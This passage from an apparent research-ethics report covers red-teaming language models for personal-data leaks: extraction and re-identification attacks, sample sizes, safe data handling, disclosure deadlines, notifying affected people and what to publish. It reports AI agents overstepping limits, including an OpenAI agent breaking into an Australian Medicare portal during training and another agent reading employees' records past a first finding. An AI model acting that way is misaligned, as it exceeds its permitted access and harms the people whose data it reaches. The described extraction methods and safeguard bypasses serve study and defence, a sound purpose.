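Here π is the share of people who have a match to find, *T* is the share of those people whom the system matches correctly, and *M* is the share whom it matches wrongly. *F* is the share of everyone else to whom it assigns a match anyway. In the Hacker News test, every user had a match to find, so π was 1, while *T* was 0.67 and *M* was 0.07. Precision was therefore about 90%. In this report's own illustration, *T* and *M* stay the same, *F* is assumed to be 0.07, and only one person in ten is assumed to have a match to find. Precision then falls to 49%.

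A cautious attacker can avoid most of these errors by naming people only when the system is very confident. Lermen and colleagues modeled a case where only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their system could still find about 9% of the matches with 90% of its answers right. A stalker or an angry colleague may act on less certain answers.

A research team should treat a wrongly named person as an affected person, with the same limits on who sees the name and the same deletion date as for someone correctly named. It should also have someone check every name before sharing it outside the team. Li's system gave seven matches its highest confidence rating, but Li read the transcripts and publications in full and accepted only six.

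### How many exposures a study needs

The 2023 ChatGPT study labeled 15,000 outputs for personal information and found that 16.9%, or about 2,535, contained details memorized from training data. The number of people was probably much smaller, since the paper describes recovering the information of "dozens of individuals". A team that wants only the overall rate can label far fewer outputs.

The sample-size calculations here are this report's own. The standard formula for estimating a proportion is

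*n* = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

where *n* is the number of outputs, *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, *p* is the expected rate and *E* is the acceptable margin of error. For a rate of 16.9% and a margin of 2 percentage points,

*n* = 1.96² × 0.169 × 0.831 / 0.02² ≈ 1,349

At that rate, about 228 of the outputs would expose personal information. Labeling 15,000 outputs reduces the margin to about 0.6 points but adds roughly 2,300 exposures. If a margin of 5 points is enough, the team needs only 216 outputs, with about 37 exposures. A team that has no estimate of the rate can run a small pilot first. Otherwise it has to assume the worst case, *p* = 0.5, which requires 2,401 outputs for a margin of 2 points.

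The formula assumes that the outputs are drawn independently and at random from the set the team wants to describe. Extraction studies rarely meet this assumption. In the ChatGPT study, some versions of the prompt produced over 100 times as much memorized text as others, so the 16.9% applies only to outputs from that attack with that mix of prompts. It doesn't measure how often an ordinary user would see somebody's address.

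A team may have good reasons to collect more:

- **Similar outputs.** Several outputs from one prompt tend to resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. With *m* outputs per prompt and a correlation of *r* between them, the team must multiply the sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. Ten outputs per prompt and a correlation of 0.1 would raise 1,349 to about 2,563.
- **Comparisons.** Showing that a fix worked, or that one model leaks more than another, requires enough cases on both sides. Separate estimates for phone numbers and home addresses also need separate samples.
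- **Rare but serious leaks.** If one output in 1,000 contains a medical record, a team needs about 3,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing one. At the ChatGPT rate, about 500 of those outputs would contain other people's details, so software should discard these before anyone reads them.

*Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, the October 2026 study by Nazare and colleagues, had a similar problem with rare events. It tested 3,000 phone numbers in each language, but two of its seven models leaked only one number each in response to German text. With a few hundred numbers, the team might have found no leaks from those two models and concluded that the language barrier prevented them.

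A team can also fix the number of exposures in advance instead of the number of outputs. If it stops at the 50th exposure, it will need about 296 outputs at the ChatGPT rate and will estimate that rate to within roughly 4 percentage points. Dividing exposures by outputs gives a slightly high estimate under this rule, because the last output is always an exposure. The formula (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *k* is the number of exposures and *n* is the number of outputs, corrects for this. An ethics board may find this plan easier to judge, because it limits the harm directly.

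### Checking a match without spreading it

A plausible phone number in a model's output may be made up, so the team has to check whether it is real. The obvious method is to search the web, but that sends the person's details to a search company, which may link them to the tester's account.

The ChatGPT study did most of its checking locally, so no outside company had to see the outputs for that part. The researchers merged four public training datasets into nine terabytes of text and indexed it so that software could look up each output. Building the index and running every search in the study took three weeks on one very large machine.

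However, local checking misses many matches. The researchers also searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, compared with 70 in the local collection. Local matches therefore give a minimum count of leaked outputs, which is enough to prove that a model leaks. A team that needs a better estimate can check every output locally, then search the web for a small random sample of those outputs and correct the local count for what it missed. The team can draw that sample from outputs without personal details, but the correction may then be less accurate for outputs that have them.

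Nazare and colleagues started with 16,700 real email addresses, phone numbers and Twitter handles from web pages in the Pile. They already held these details, so they learned nothing new about anyone when an attack succeeded. The main risk came from how they handled the data. They sent the English text surrounding the contact details to Google's Gemini service for translation, and they acknowledge in their ethics statement that these extracts contained personal information. They also sent search queries based on 600 of the translations to Tavily, a web-search service, to check that the translated text wasn't already online.

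The team disclosed all of this, which many papers don't do. It contacted none of the people, reported only totals, and shared the dataset only with researchers who sign a data-use agreement and pass an institutional check. But the team probably didn't need Google's service. It paraphrased the same passages with models on its own machines, and the translation model, Gemma 3, can also be downloaded. Translating locally would have been slower but would have kept the extracts in-house.

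If an outside service is unavoidable, a team can swap real details for invented ones before sending the text and restore them afterwards. Jathanna's tool does this on the user's own computer. Its detection score, which combines missed details and false alarms, was about 99%, and a language model failed to recover any of the originals from 100 altered messages. Both tests used made-up data. With 16,700 passages, even a 1% miss rate would mean sending out well over 100 people's details. Swapping a name also doesn't help if the rest of the passage makes it obvious who the person is.

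### Storing and deleting the results

The team can record most results without the personal details. It can log the type of detail, the date, the query and whether there was a match, and have software mask the detail itself before anyone opens the file. Hashing, which replaces a phone number with a scrambled code, isn't a safe substitute for masking. There are so few possible phone numbers that anyone with the codes can hash every number and see which codes match.

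Masking has to cover everything the model produces. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, models that showed their reasoning sometimes withheld a protected detail from the answer but repeated it in the reasoning. Depending on the model, this happened in 3% to 49% of complete replies. A team that masks only the final answers would leave those details in its logs.

The team has to keep some personal details for a while because it may need them to confirm a match or warn someone. Two named people should hold these details in an encrypted file, separate from the working data, with a log of every access. The rest of the team can work with case numbers.

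The protocol should set the deletion date before the first query. A sensible rule is to delete the unmasked details as soon as the team has verified the matches and finished any notifications, with a fixed final date in case those steps take too long. Earlier deletion may leave the team unable to warn anyone. "When the project ends" is too vague, since projects often continue as follow-up papers. The team also has to delete copies in backups, slides, shared notebooks and the chat history in the tester's account. The company behind a commercial chatbot may keep its own copy of the conversations, so the team should check the retention settings before it starts.

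### When to stop

Vulnerability disclosure policies, which tell outside testers what an organization allows, often include a rule for testers who come across personal data. In 2020 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a template policy for federal agencies. It requires testers who confirm a flaw or encounter sensitive data to stop the test, immediately notify the agency they are testing, and not disclose the data to anyone else.

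A rule to stop at the first exposed record works well for ordinary security flaws, where one record is enough to show that the flaw exists. Under that rule, Codewall's agent would have stopped at the first record in McKinsey's database instead of reading employees' search histories. An extraction study that followed the rule literally would end at the first phone number it extracted, so it could not measure how often extraction succeeds.

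A team that needs to measure a rate can keep the principle and set two limits. The first is the number of exposures that its sample size justifies, and the team stops querying when it reaches that number, even if the results are interesting. The second is a single exposure of any kind of information that the ethics board didn't approve. These kinds should include private conversations, medical records, information about children and signs that somebody is in hiding. The team also stops at any sign that the system is reading live records rather than repeating its training data.

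Someone who isn't involved in the daily testing should decide whether the test can resume, since the people running it will want to finish. If an agent does the testing, the software that controls it needs to enforce the limits, because an agent can read thousands of records before anyone checks. The software should cut off the agent's access when it reaches a limit and save the query log, which the developer will need to find the fault.

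## Reporting the weakness to the developer or data holder

Once a team has stopped querying, it knows about a weakness that the developer or data holder may not have noticed. Security researchers report such weaknesses through coordinated disclosure, a private report followed by an embargo on publication. This works best when somebody can fix the flaw and get the fix to users before the embargo ends, but neither is certain when a model has memorized somebody's phone number.

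### How coordinated disclosure works

The tester writes to the organization's security contact, describes the flaw in enough detail for staff to reproduce it, and gives a planned publication date. The organization confirms the flaw, then develops and releases a fix. Both sides then publish details of the flaw, usually under an identifier from CVE, a public catalog of known flaws.

If testers can't reach the organization, or the flaw affects several organizations, a coordinator can help. The best known is CERT/CC, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how CERT/CC staff try to verify a report, decide whether to take the case, and then approach the vendor. They decline some valid reports because the flaw is minor or they are short of time, so testers need their own plan for reaching the developer.

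The two most useful models for an embargo are CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* and Project Zero's *90+30 policy*. Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products.

| | CERT/CC | Google Project Zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deadline | 45 days, with or without a fix | 90 days, with or without a fix |
| Vendor fixes the flaw in time | Date is negotiable | Details come out 30 days after the fix |
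| Vendor needs longer | Possible for hard changes, such as to a technical standard | 14 more days, if the vendor will have a fix by then |
| Attackers already use the flaw | Publication will probably come sooner | 7 days instead of 90 |

Project Zero's extra 30 days give users time to install the fix. If a vendor fixes a flaw on day 47, Project Zero publishes the details on day 77.

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of a new disclosure practice. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it also announces the affected vendor and product and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explained that companies often build on other vendors' software and need to know that a fix is coming. The trial was still running in November 2026, when Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed flaws the team had reported to Apple on October 30.

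An early notice of this kind could also be useful for AI models. A hospital that runs its patient helpline on someone else's model would want to know that a tester has reported a leak of personal data. But the notice could tempt people to look for the leak, and a chatbot is much easier to probe than a phone's operating system. A team could instead ask the developer to warn its business customers privately.

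### Why the deadlines are fixed

For over a decade, Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Google Project Zero (2019, last updated 2025) says that many fixes took more than six months and some flaws were never fixed. Attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so secrecy protected users less than it appeared to. CERT/CC adds that without a responsible route to publication, people who find flaws often feel they have to publish to force the vendor to act.

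The results look good. By July 2025, Google's Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws that were new or fixed, and had published only 95 without a fix. Google had granted exceptions in about ten cases, the longest being 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, a pair of flaws in processors from several manufacturers. But these figures come from the team that sets the deadlines, and there is no comparison group. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors handle its reports ahead of other people's, so a doctoral student who sends the same report may not get the same attention.

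The main objection to a fixed deadline is that publishing an unpatched flaw endangers users. Project Zero thinks the danger is small, because it usually publishes only one of the several flaws an attacker would need to combine. Anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could probably have found another way in.

That argument is much weaker for attacks on models. Li's re-identification attack needed only consumer chatbots, so a reader who learned the full method would have little left to build. A deadline puts the same pressure on an AI developer as on a software vendor, but it may do more harm to the people affected. A team can reduce that harm by keeping the deadline but withholding details of the method.

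AI has also made embargoes harder to keep. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a Linux flaw called Dirty Frag. A researcher had negotiated a five-day embargo, but other people independently found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any Linux distribution had a fix ready. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau from a security mailing list. Tarreau had predicted "the death of embargoes" and now releases fixes quickly with few details.

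Developers fix hosted chatbots on their own servers, so attackers have no published patch to study. But other people can still discover the weakness by typing into the chatbot, and this becomes more likely the longer an embargo lasts.

### What the recipient can fix

The developer of a hosted model can block a known attack within days by filtering requests or outputs, but the model still contains the memorized text. Reliably removing that text requires training a new model, which may take longer than any standard embargo. A 90-day embargo therefore gives the developer reasonable time to add a filter and check related attacks, but a team shouldn't assume that the model itself will have changed by then.

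The team can check the filter by repeating queries that have already exposed somebody's details. This exposes nobody new, but it can't show whether the model still gives out other people's details. The developer can check that by running a larger test on its own training data and reporting the totals.

If a model's weights are downloadable, the developer can't recall copies people already have, but it can publish a cleaner version and warn people who run the old one to filter its outputs. CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure period would often be long enough for that, and waiting longer won't fix the old copies. However, publishing the method creates a risk that lasts as long as people use those copies.

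When the weakness is in a dataset, the data holder can take it offline in minutes, but people who have already downloaded it keep their copies. Speed therefore matters more than it does for a software flaw. The tester should ask the data holder to restrict access immediately, while the two sides check the finding, and should agree on a publication date with them separately. The data holder can restrict access by requiring researchers to apply and sign an agreement, which preserves much of the dataset's value.

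Developers train on overlapping web pages and use similar methods, so an attack on one model may work on others. It is fairest for all affected developers to share one publication date, because the first to publish a detailed fix could expose the rest. Security organizations differ on how widely to share a report before that date. CERT/CC often informs outside experts and vendors whose products aren't affected. Google Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties, because sharing has led to leaks and slower fixes. For an extraction study, a sensible compromise is to send each affected developer the method and the results for its own models, and to leave personal information out of anything sent more widely.

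An embargo doesn't suspend anyone's legal duties. The 72-hour limit for reporting a data breach to a European regulator still applies to the developer, even if the tester has promised to say nothing for 90 days.

### The ChatGPT study

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* describes an attack on ChatGPT that the researchers discovered on July 11, 2023. They reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and allowed 90 days, until November 28, before publishing. They also shared their findings with the developers of the other models they studied, including LLaMA and Falcon, although the ChatGPT attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried.

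The 90 days followed normal security practice, but the 50 days before them deserve more attention. In early August, before OpenAI received the report, several other people found the same odd behavior, and at least one posted about it publicly. They didn't realize that ChatGPT was repeating training data, and neither had the research team at first.

The paper doesn't say when the researchers understood what they had found, so it's hard to judge how much of the delay they could have avoided. A team in this position should send a short warning as soon as it confirms that one real person's details came from the model, and follow up with the rates when the measurements are finished.

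By the end of the embargo, the researchers thought it was safe to publish. In an accompanying blog post, they distinguished between blocking their particular attack, which is fairly easy, and fixing the underlying weakness, which is that the model has memorized its training data. A few days later, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun warning people who tried the attack that they might be violating its terms.

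Later work supports the distinction. The revised version of the study, published at ICLR in 2025, describes two attacks instead of one. Together, they recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) then tested four models available in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word, without the researchers bypassing any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced some books nearly in full after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of the Harry Potter novel.

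These results show that commercial models could still reproduce long passages of training text two years after the ChatGPT report. They are much weaker evidence about phone numbers, because a famous novel appears in many places online, while Peter W.'s details appeared on six pages. All four models also have successors, in which developers may have reduced the problem. A team that wants to report a privacy leak in a current model needs evidence from that model.

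### Anthropic's interviews and the 2013 genome study

Li reported her findings much faster. Anthropic released the interviews on December 4, 2025, and she wrote to the company the next day. She explained her method and included a few examples of interviewees she had re-identified. She asked Anthropic to take the dataset down at least temporarily, tell participants about the risk, and ask for their consent again.

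The dataset's main contact and Anthropic's privacy team replied jointly, relying on participants' consent and treating the redactions as a courtesy. Anthropic changed the dataset's documentation to say that participants had consented to the release of their "raw transcripts", but had done nothing further by January 8, 2026.

Anthropic had a reasonable case against permanent removal. Researchers were using a dataset that participants had agreed to make public, and six matches among 1,250 interviews is a small number. If a company withdrew a dataset whenever someone identified a participant, few detailed interview collections would stay public. Removing the dataset also wouldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded.

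Consent to publish a transcript doesn't show that participants understood an AI agent could find their names. As Li had warned, the number of identifiable interviews was likely to grow.

Her request to hide the data temporarily was the stronger of the two. One day after release, few people were likely to have copies, and Anthropic could have restored the files a week later with little disruption. Participants whose names came out during that week couldn't have undone the exposure. Li's account only summarizes Anthropic's reply, so it may leave out reasons Anthropic had for refusing.

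The National Institutes of Health (NIH) responded differently to a similar warning in 2013. *Identifying Personal Genomes by Surname Inference* (Gymrek, McGuire and colleagues, 2013) showed that researchers could name men whose anonymous genomes were in a public research collection. Sons usually inherit both a surname and a Y chromosome from their fathers, and genealogy websites let people search for surnames by Y-chromosome markers. The researchers used those sites to find a man's likely surname, then narrowed the search with his age and home state. Using public family records, they identified nearly 50 people, including relatives who were not the original targets.

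The researchers told NIH before they published. Two of its institutes then moved participants' ages out of public view, so that only approved researchers could see them, and left the genomes public. This made the same attack harder without ending research on the collection, though anyone who had already saved the ages still had them.

NIH had an easier choice than Anthropic because it could remove one clue that helped identify people and keep nearly all the scientific value. In the interviews, a scientist's description of her research can help identify her, but it is also the content that makes the interview useful. Anthropic could still have kept most of the dataset public and required people to apply for access to the 125 interviews with scientists, or just to the 24 that mentioned published work. That would have been closer to NIH's response than leaving everything up or taking everything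 down.

The examples in Li's report let Anthropic verify the attack, but they may also have revealed to its staff the names of people who thought they were anonymous. A tester can send transcript numbers first and supply a name through an encrypted channel only if the data holder needs it. For an extraction study, the query and a masked output will often be enough, because the developer can reproduce the rest.

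### How slow notice can go wrong

Standard disclosure deadlines start when the finder reports a weakness, so they don't limit how long the finder can wait before reporting it. An incident in Australia in 2026 shows why that matters. An OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines broke into a government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), this happened during internal training and evaluation. The incident was not a red-teaming study, and neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent reached anyone's personal records.

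*Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to June 18. It was already early morning on June 19 in Australia. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, Australian time, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on September 10, 29 days later.

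The email went to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff found it about a day and a half later during a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office didn't hear about it until nine days after the email arrived. The government was not confident it understood what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on September 22, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

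*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that Albanese criticized both the delay and the use of a general mailbox. An outside researcher who reported a software flaw to that mailbox would have followed normal practice. But OpenAI was reporting that its own agent had broken in, and the agency needed to know at once what the agent had read and whether it still had access.

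A red team is in the same position if its agent reaches live records. It should call the data holder the same day, ask a named person to confirm receiving the message, and contact the national cybersecurity agency if nobody answers. The danger from memorized data is usually less immediate, so the team could have up to three working days after the first confirmed case to write a clear report. It should put these limits in its protocol, because a team in the middle of a promising experiment will always have reasons to wait.

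### Where to send a report

For a leak in a commercial model, the tester should normally start with the developer's security contact and copy its privacy team. Security staff can reproduce the attack, while privacy staff decide whether the law requires the company to notify anyone. For a dataset, it is better to contact the people who maintain it and the privacy team, as in Li's case. If they don't respond, the website that hosts the data may be able to restrict access.

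Many companies also pay for reports through reward programs, often called bug bounties, but these programs treat personal data in different ways:

- **Google** extended its rewards to generative AI in October 2023. Its criteria included extraction of training data that revealed sensitive, non-public information, and excluded extraction of public information. Peter W.'s phone number would have fallen outside them. In October 2025 Google created a separate AI program that rewards, among other things, attacks that steal a user's personal data.
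- **OpenAI** excluded problems with the content of a model's answers when it opened its security program in April 2023, unless they also affected the security of its services. It argued that such problems aren't separate bugs that it can fix directly. A safety program that it opened in March 2026 covers attacks that trick an agent into leaking a user's data, which is a different problem from memorized text.
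- **Microsoft** lists the reconstruction of training data as a type of flaw in its severity guide for AI systems, so a report about memorized records at least has a recognized category.
- **Anthropic** has aimed its model-safety rewards mainly at general ways around its safeguards, especially for requests about weapons.

Program rules change often, so the tester should read the current version before submitting a report. A company may accept a report through its security contact even if its reward program wouldn't pay for it. None of these programs is an obvious place to report the re-identification of people in a published dataset, because the company's software may be working as intended.

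Accepting a reward can also create problems. Some programs forbid participants to publish without the company's permission, which would make a fixed embargo indefinite. Many run on outside platforms, so evidence that contains a real address would pass through another company. Paying for each finding rewards the tester for exposing more people, and an ethics board should know about any such arrangement in advance. A university team can avoid most of these problems by reporting outside the reward program and declining payment.

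No central service yet takes a report about an AI model and reliably forwards it to every developer it affects. CERT/CC's parent institute set up a response team for AI security in 2023, but memorized personal data may not look like a conventional security flaw. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard report form, disclosure programs that cover more kinds of AI flaws, and a coordination center to pass reports to all the affected companies. Such a center would be particularly useful for extraction studies because one attack may work on many models. It would also need strict rules about personal data so that it doesn't become another organization holding the exposed details.

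## Telling the people whose information was found

A developer that receives a report may fix its model without telling the people whose details the model revealed. The team therefore has to decide whether to tell them itself, and it has five main choices.

| Choice | What affected people gain | What it costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell everyone | All of them can protect themselves or complain | The team must find ways to reach people it would otherwise leave alone, and alarms many who can do little |
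| Tell those at serious risk | The people who most need a warning get one | The team has to study their details closely enough to judge the danger, and may misjudge it |
| Tell only those shown in the paper | They can refuse to appear | Everyone else stays uninformed, including people in more danger |
| Post a general notice | Anyone who sees it can ask about their own details | Few affected people will see it |
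| Tell no one | No alarm, and no further handling of their details | They can't protect themselves, object or ask for deletion |

### What a message is worth

A warning is most useful to someone who can act on it. A woman hiding from a violent partner can ask a website to take down the page that gives her address, and she can alert her children's school. Peter W. could have changed his phone number, but a warning would mostly have told him about a problem he couldn't fix.

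Some people would still want to know. They may also have a right to complain, which they can't use if they never hear what happened. But notifying them can cause distress. Li lists emotional distress among the harms to the scientists she re-identified, and expects it to arise when they find out that someone has linked their names to what they said about using AI. Because of this risk, it makes sense to word the message carefully and to send it only when the team is sure of the match. If a colleague could make the same match, though, the risk of distress is a poor reason to stay silent, since most people would rather hear it from the researchers first.

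The effort and privacy risk involved in reaching people depend on what the model produced. The team can email the owner of an extracted address, or use the forum to message someone known only by a forum nickname. But to warn the nurse behind the gardening posts that she could be identified, the team would have to identify her itself.

Messages can also go to the wrong person. If Lermen and colleagues had written to all 11 scientists their agent named without first checking the matches, the two they rejected would have received a confusing letter about an interview they probably never gave. Asking the other nine to confirm their matches would tell anyone wrongly named that a candid interview seems to fit them. Anthropic recruited the interviewees, so it might have been able to write to all of them without working out who gave which interview, and Li asked it to do so.

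A general notice avoids these problems but reaches few people. Press coverage reaches more. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) reports that in May 2026 MIT Technology Review covered research into how people can use chatbots to find others' personal information. Readers can learn from a headline like that one that chatbots give out phone numbers, but not whether their own are among them.

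A team can make a notice more useful by letting people check whether their own information was found. Have I Been Pwned, a website that tells people whether their email address appears in known data breaches, shows results from sensitive breaches only to people who prove they own the address. A research team could adopt the same rule, though it would have to keep the extracted addresses for as long as the service ran.

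### The New York Times addresses

In November 2023 Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University Bloomington, emailed a New York Times reporter and explained that he had obtained the reporter's email address from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. His team had extracted work and personal email addresses for more than 30 of the newspaper's employees.

In an account reprinted by the Oman Observer as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), the reporter called the message "alarming" but acknowledged that the address was no secret. The alarm seems to have come from what the result implied about more sensitive information. The account mentions no way to get the address out of the model. The message gave the reporter knowledge, which led to an article and a public response from OpenAI. Few affected people could do as much with the same message.

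About 80% of the work addresses on the list were correct, but many of the personal ones were slightly or entirely wrong. Anyone using such a list to notify people would send some messages to dead accounts and perhaps a few to strangers. A notification should never repeat the extracted details, because the wrong person may open it.

The article doesn't say whether Zhu wrote to the other employees. They had as good a claim to hear from him as the reporter did, and so did the people on the short list of verified Times addresses the researchers gave the model at the start. Writing to a journalist also brings publicity. If a team plans to contact only one affected person, an ethics board should ask why it chose that person.

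Zhu also co-authored *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023), which tested the same kind of extraction on public datasets, including the Enron emails. The researchers deleted all extracted details immediately after checking them and notified the companies that provide the models. Their ethics board agreed that "no human subjects are involved". Deleting the details so quickly makes it impractical to warn people later, and a board that has found no human subjects has little reason to ask whether anyone should be warned.

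### A decision to contact no one

The October 2026 study by Nazare and colleagues, *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, involved far more people, using 4,695 email addresses, 9,005 Twitter handles and 3,000 phone numbers. GPT-J, one of its seven models, reproduced 2,241 of these items in response to English text. The team says it did not try to identify or contact anyone.

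The paper's ethics statement gives several reasons: the details were already in a public dataset, and so in the models' training data, before the study began; they may still be on the open web; and the team reported only totals. The team made no formal disclosure to the developers because all the models have downloadable weights and the finding concerns multilingual training in general.

The first reason is true but incomplete, because the study produced new information by showing that a particular model would reproduce those 2,241 details. Reporting only totals protects people from the paper's readers but doesn't stop the model from reproducing their details. The team acknowledges that its web searches tested whether its translations were online, not whether the original details still were. Some of the pages may have disappeared since the dataset came out in 2020, perhaps because the people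 on them wanted them removed.

The reasons for not telling the developers are weaker. Meta and Alibaba, which make the Llama and Qwen models in the study, could still remove the affected passages before they train the next versions. Even when a finding is general, a team can send developers the specific records that leaked.

The ethics statement leaves out a better argument for not writing to individuals. The team gave each model the 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, that came before the contact detail on the original page. When the team paraphrased that text in English, the models leaked only about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. A stranger would therefore usually need something close to the original page, which already shows the contact detail. The study added very little to most people's risk, and thousands of emails about it would have caused more worry than they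 prevented.

The team could still have posted a public notice with almost no effort. The team holds a curated list of real contact details and offers to share it with approved researchers, so the people on the list have a stake in what happens to it. The notice could say which dataset the details came from and how to ask for removal. Most of the authors work at universities in Rome and Luxembourg, and if they rely on the GDPR's disproportionate-effort exception to avoid informing people individually, they must still make that information public.

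### What breach law would require

Breach-notification law requires the organization that held the data to tell people. Under the GDPR, the controller must tell the affected people only if the risk to them is likely to be high, which is a higher threshold than for telling the regulator. If contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, the controller must make a public announcement instead.

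Every US state has its own breach notification law. Most apply when an outsider obtains someone's name together with a Social Security number, a driver's license number or bank details. Many also cover medical information, but a name and home address are generally not enough to require notice.

The European rules may loosen. The governments' negotiating position of October 2026 would lengthen deadlines and change which breaches organizations report, but Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) notes that no existing duty has changed yet.

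None of this normally obliges a tester to notify anyone about a leak in somebody else's model. Testers do have that duty if there is a breach of their own file of extracted details, such as when a laptop containing it goes missing.

The European distinction between risk and high risk is still a sensible guide for a tester, because it reserves personal warnings for people who may come to real harm. But breach law assumes that the data holder knows how to reach its customers. A developer that trained on web pages has no relationship with Peter W. and would probably post an announcement he never saw, while the tester may have his email address on the screen. When a person is in serious danger and the developer can't or won't write to them, the tester has a good moral reason to do so, regardless of who is legally responsible.

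### What medical researchers do

Medical researchers face a similar decision when a brain scan for a memory study shows what may be a tumor. In 2008, Susan Wolf and colleagues recommended sorting such findings by their likely net benefit to the participant. They said researchers should disclose a finding that reveals a grave condition doctors can treat, may disclose one with a possible benefit, and generally should not disclose one that is unlikely to help. In *Anticipate and Communicate* (2013), a US presidential commission on bioethics urged researchers to plan for unexpected findings and explain the plan when they ask for consent.

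Much of this applies to AI red-teaming. Before the first query, a team can decide which findings would lead to a warning. It can then confirm each of those findings and consider whether the person could act on it. The plan also has to fit the study's legal basis, since the US exemption for information recorded without identifiers forbids researchers from contacting the people concerned.

The comparison fails on consent. A participant in a scanning study can say in advance that she doesn't want to hear about unexpected findings, and a doctor can explain the result if she does. Affected people never enrolled, so nobody has asked what they would want, and nobody has the doctor's role of explaining the result. The tester also bears more responsibility than the person who reads the scan, because a re-identification test creates the link between a name and an interview, whereas a scan doesn't cause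 the tumor it finds. The team therefore has a stronger duty to limit the damage, though telling the person is only one way to do so.

### An example with 200 people

All the figures in this example are invented. A team has extracted and verified the details of 200 people from a commercial chatbot. For 185 of them, the team found only an email address or a work phone number. It found home addresses for another 12 and health details for the remaining 3.

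The source pages show that 7 of the 12 had published their own address, mostly for a business, and that someone else had posted the other 5 addresses. Two of the three pages with health details are still online, and the third is no longer online. The team wants to print two masked examples in its paper, both from the group of 185.

| Rule | Who hears about it | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tell everyone | All the people found | 200 |
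| Tell those at serious risk | 5 whose address someone else posted, 3 with health details | 8 |
| Tell only those shown in the paper | The 2 in the masked examples | 2 |
| Post a general notice | Nobody directly | 0 |
| Tell no one | Nobody | 0 |
| GDPR duty to inform, for a European team | Everyone, unless an exception applies | Up to 200 |
| GDPR breach rule, for the developer | Probably the same 8, or the public if the developer can't reach them | 8 or a notice |
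| Typical US state breach law, for the data holder | At most the 3 with health details, in states that cover them | 0 to 3 |
| Medical practice | The 5, and the 2 whose health details are on a page they can ask to have removed | 7, with 1 left to judgment |

A team outside Europe should write to the eight people at serious risk and post a notice for the rest. It should also ask the two people in the paper's examples for permission, as the GPT-2 team did with the person whose information it printed, or use invented examples. Telling only those two would protect the team from complaints about its paper but leave the eight uninformed. A European team would struggle to argue that sending 185 short messages would take disproportionate effort, so it should expect to write to nearly everyone.

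The team should notify the eight people as soon as it has confirmed their details, even if the embargo won't end for months. The message doesn't need to describe the method, so it reveals little. The other messages can wait until publication, because telling 185 strangers about an unfixed weakness would make the embargo hard to keep.

An unexpected email about leaked data looks like a scam, so the message should name the university and give a phone number that the recipient can find independently on the university's website. It should explain what kind of information was exposed and which page it came from. It should also say what the recipient can do, when the team will delete its copy, and that no reply is necessary.

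Letters to the five home addresses need the most care. A person in hiding may take a stranger's letter as proof that someone has found her, and another member of the household may open it. If there is any sign of either danger, the team should ask an organization that supports victims of abuse how to contact the person, without revealing her name.

The person whose health page is no longer online is the hardest to help. If the model's output gives only a nickname and the forum account no longer exists, the red team could reach her only by working out who she is. The team should leave her unidentified and ask the developer to block that output first.

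## Deciding what to publish

A warning to an affected person can stay private, but anyone can read a published paper, including people who want to copy the attack. A typical study produces seven things, and the team can decide on each one separately.

| Item | Who benefits if the team releases it | Who is in danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The finding | Users, who can share less; data holders, who can restrict access | People already in the data, because attackers learn that it is worth searching |
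| The numbers | Anyone judging how serious the problem is | Few people, unless a group is so small that a total points to someone |
| Examples | Readers who would otherwise doubt or misunderstand the result | The person in the example |
| Prompts | Researchers repeating the test; developers working on a fix | People in the same data, from attackers who couldn't have written the prompts |
| Code | The same researchers and developers, who save weeks of work | Large numbers of people, because code makes the attack cheap to repeat |
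| The list of people | Almost nobody outside the team, except a data holder that needs to warn them | Everyone on the list |
| Raw outputs | Researchers checking the team's counts | Anyone whose details the masking missed |

No team should publish the list of people whose information was exposed, and most should publish the finding and the numbers. Decisions about examples, prompts and code are harder.

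### What two teams held back

Li published her counts, the cost of each attempt and the general procedure for her attack on the Anthropic interviews. She withheld names, code, detailed prompts and the steps that got past safeguards. She argued that publishing adds little risk because agents with web search are widely available, the attack takes no special equipment or skill, and motivated attackers may already have discovered it. She weighed that risk against the benefit of letting other researchers measure the problem and develop defenses.

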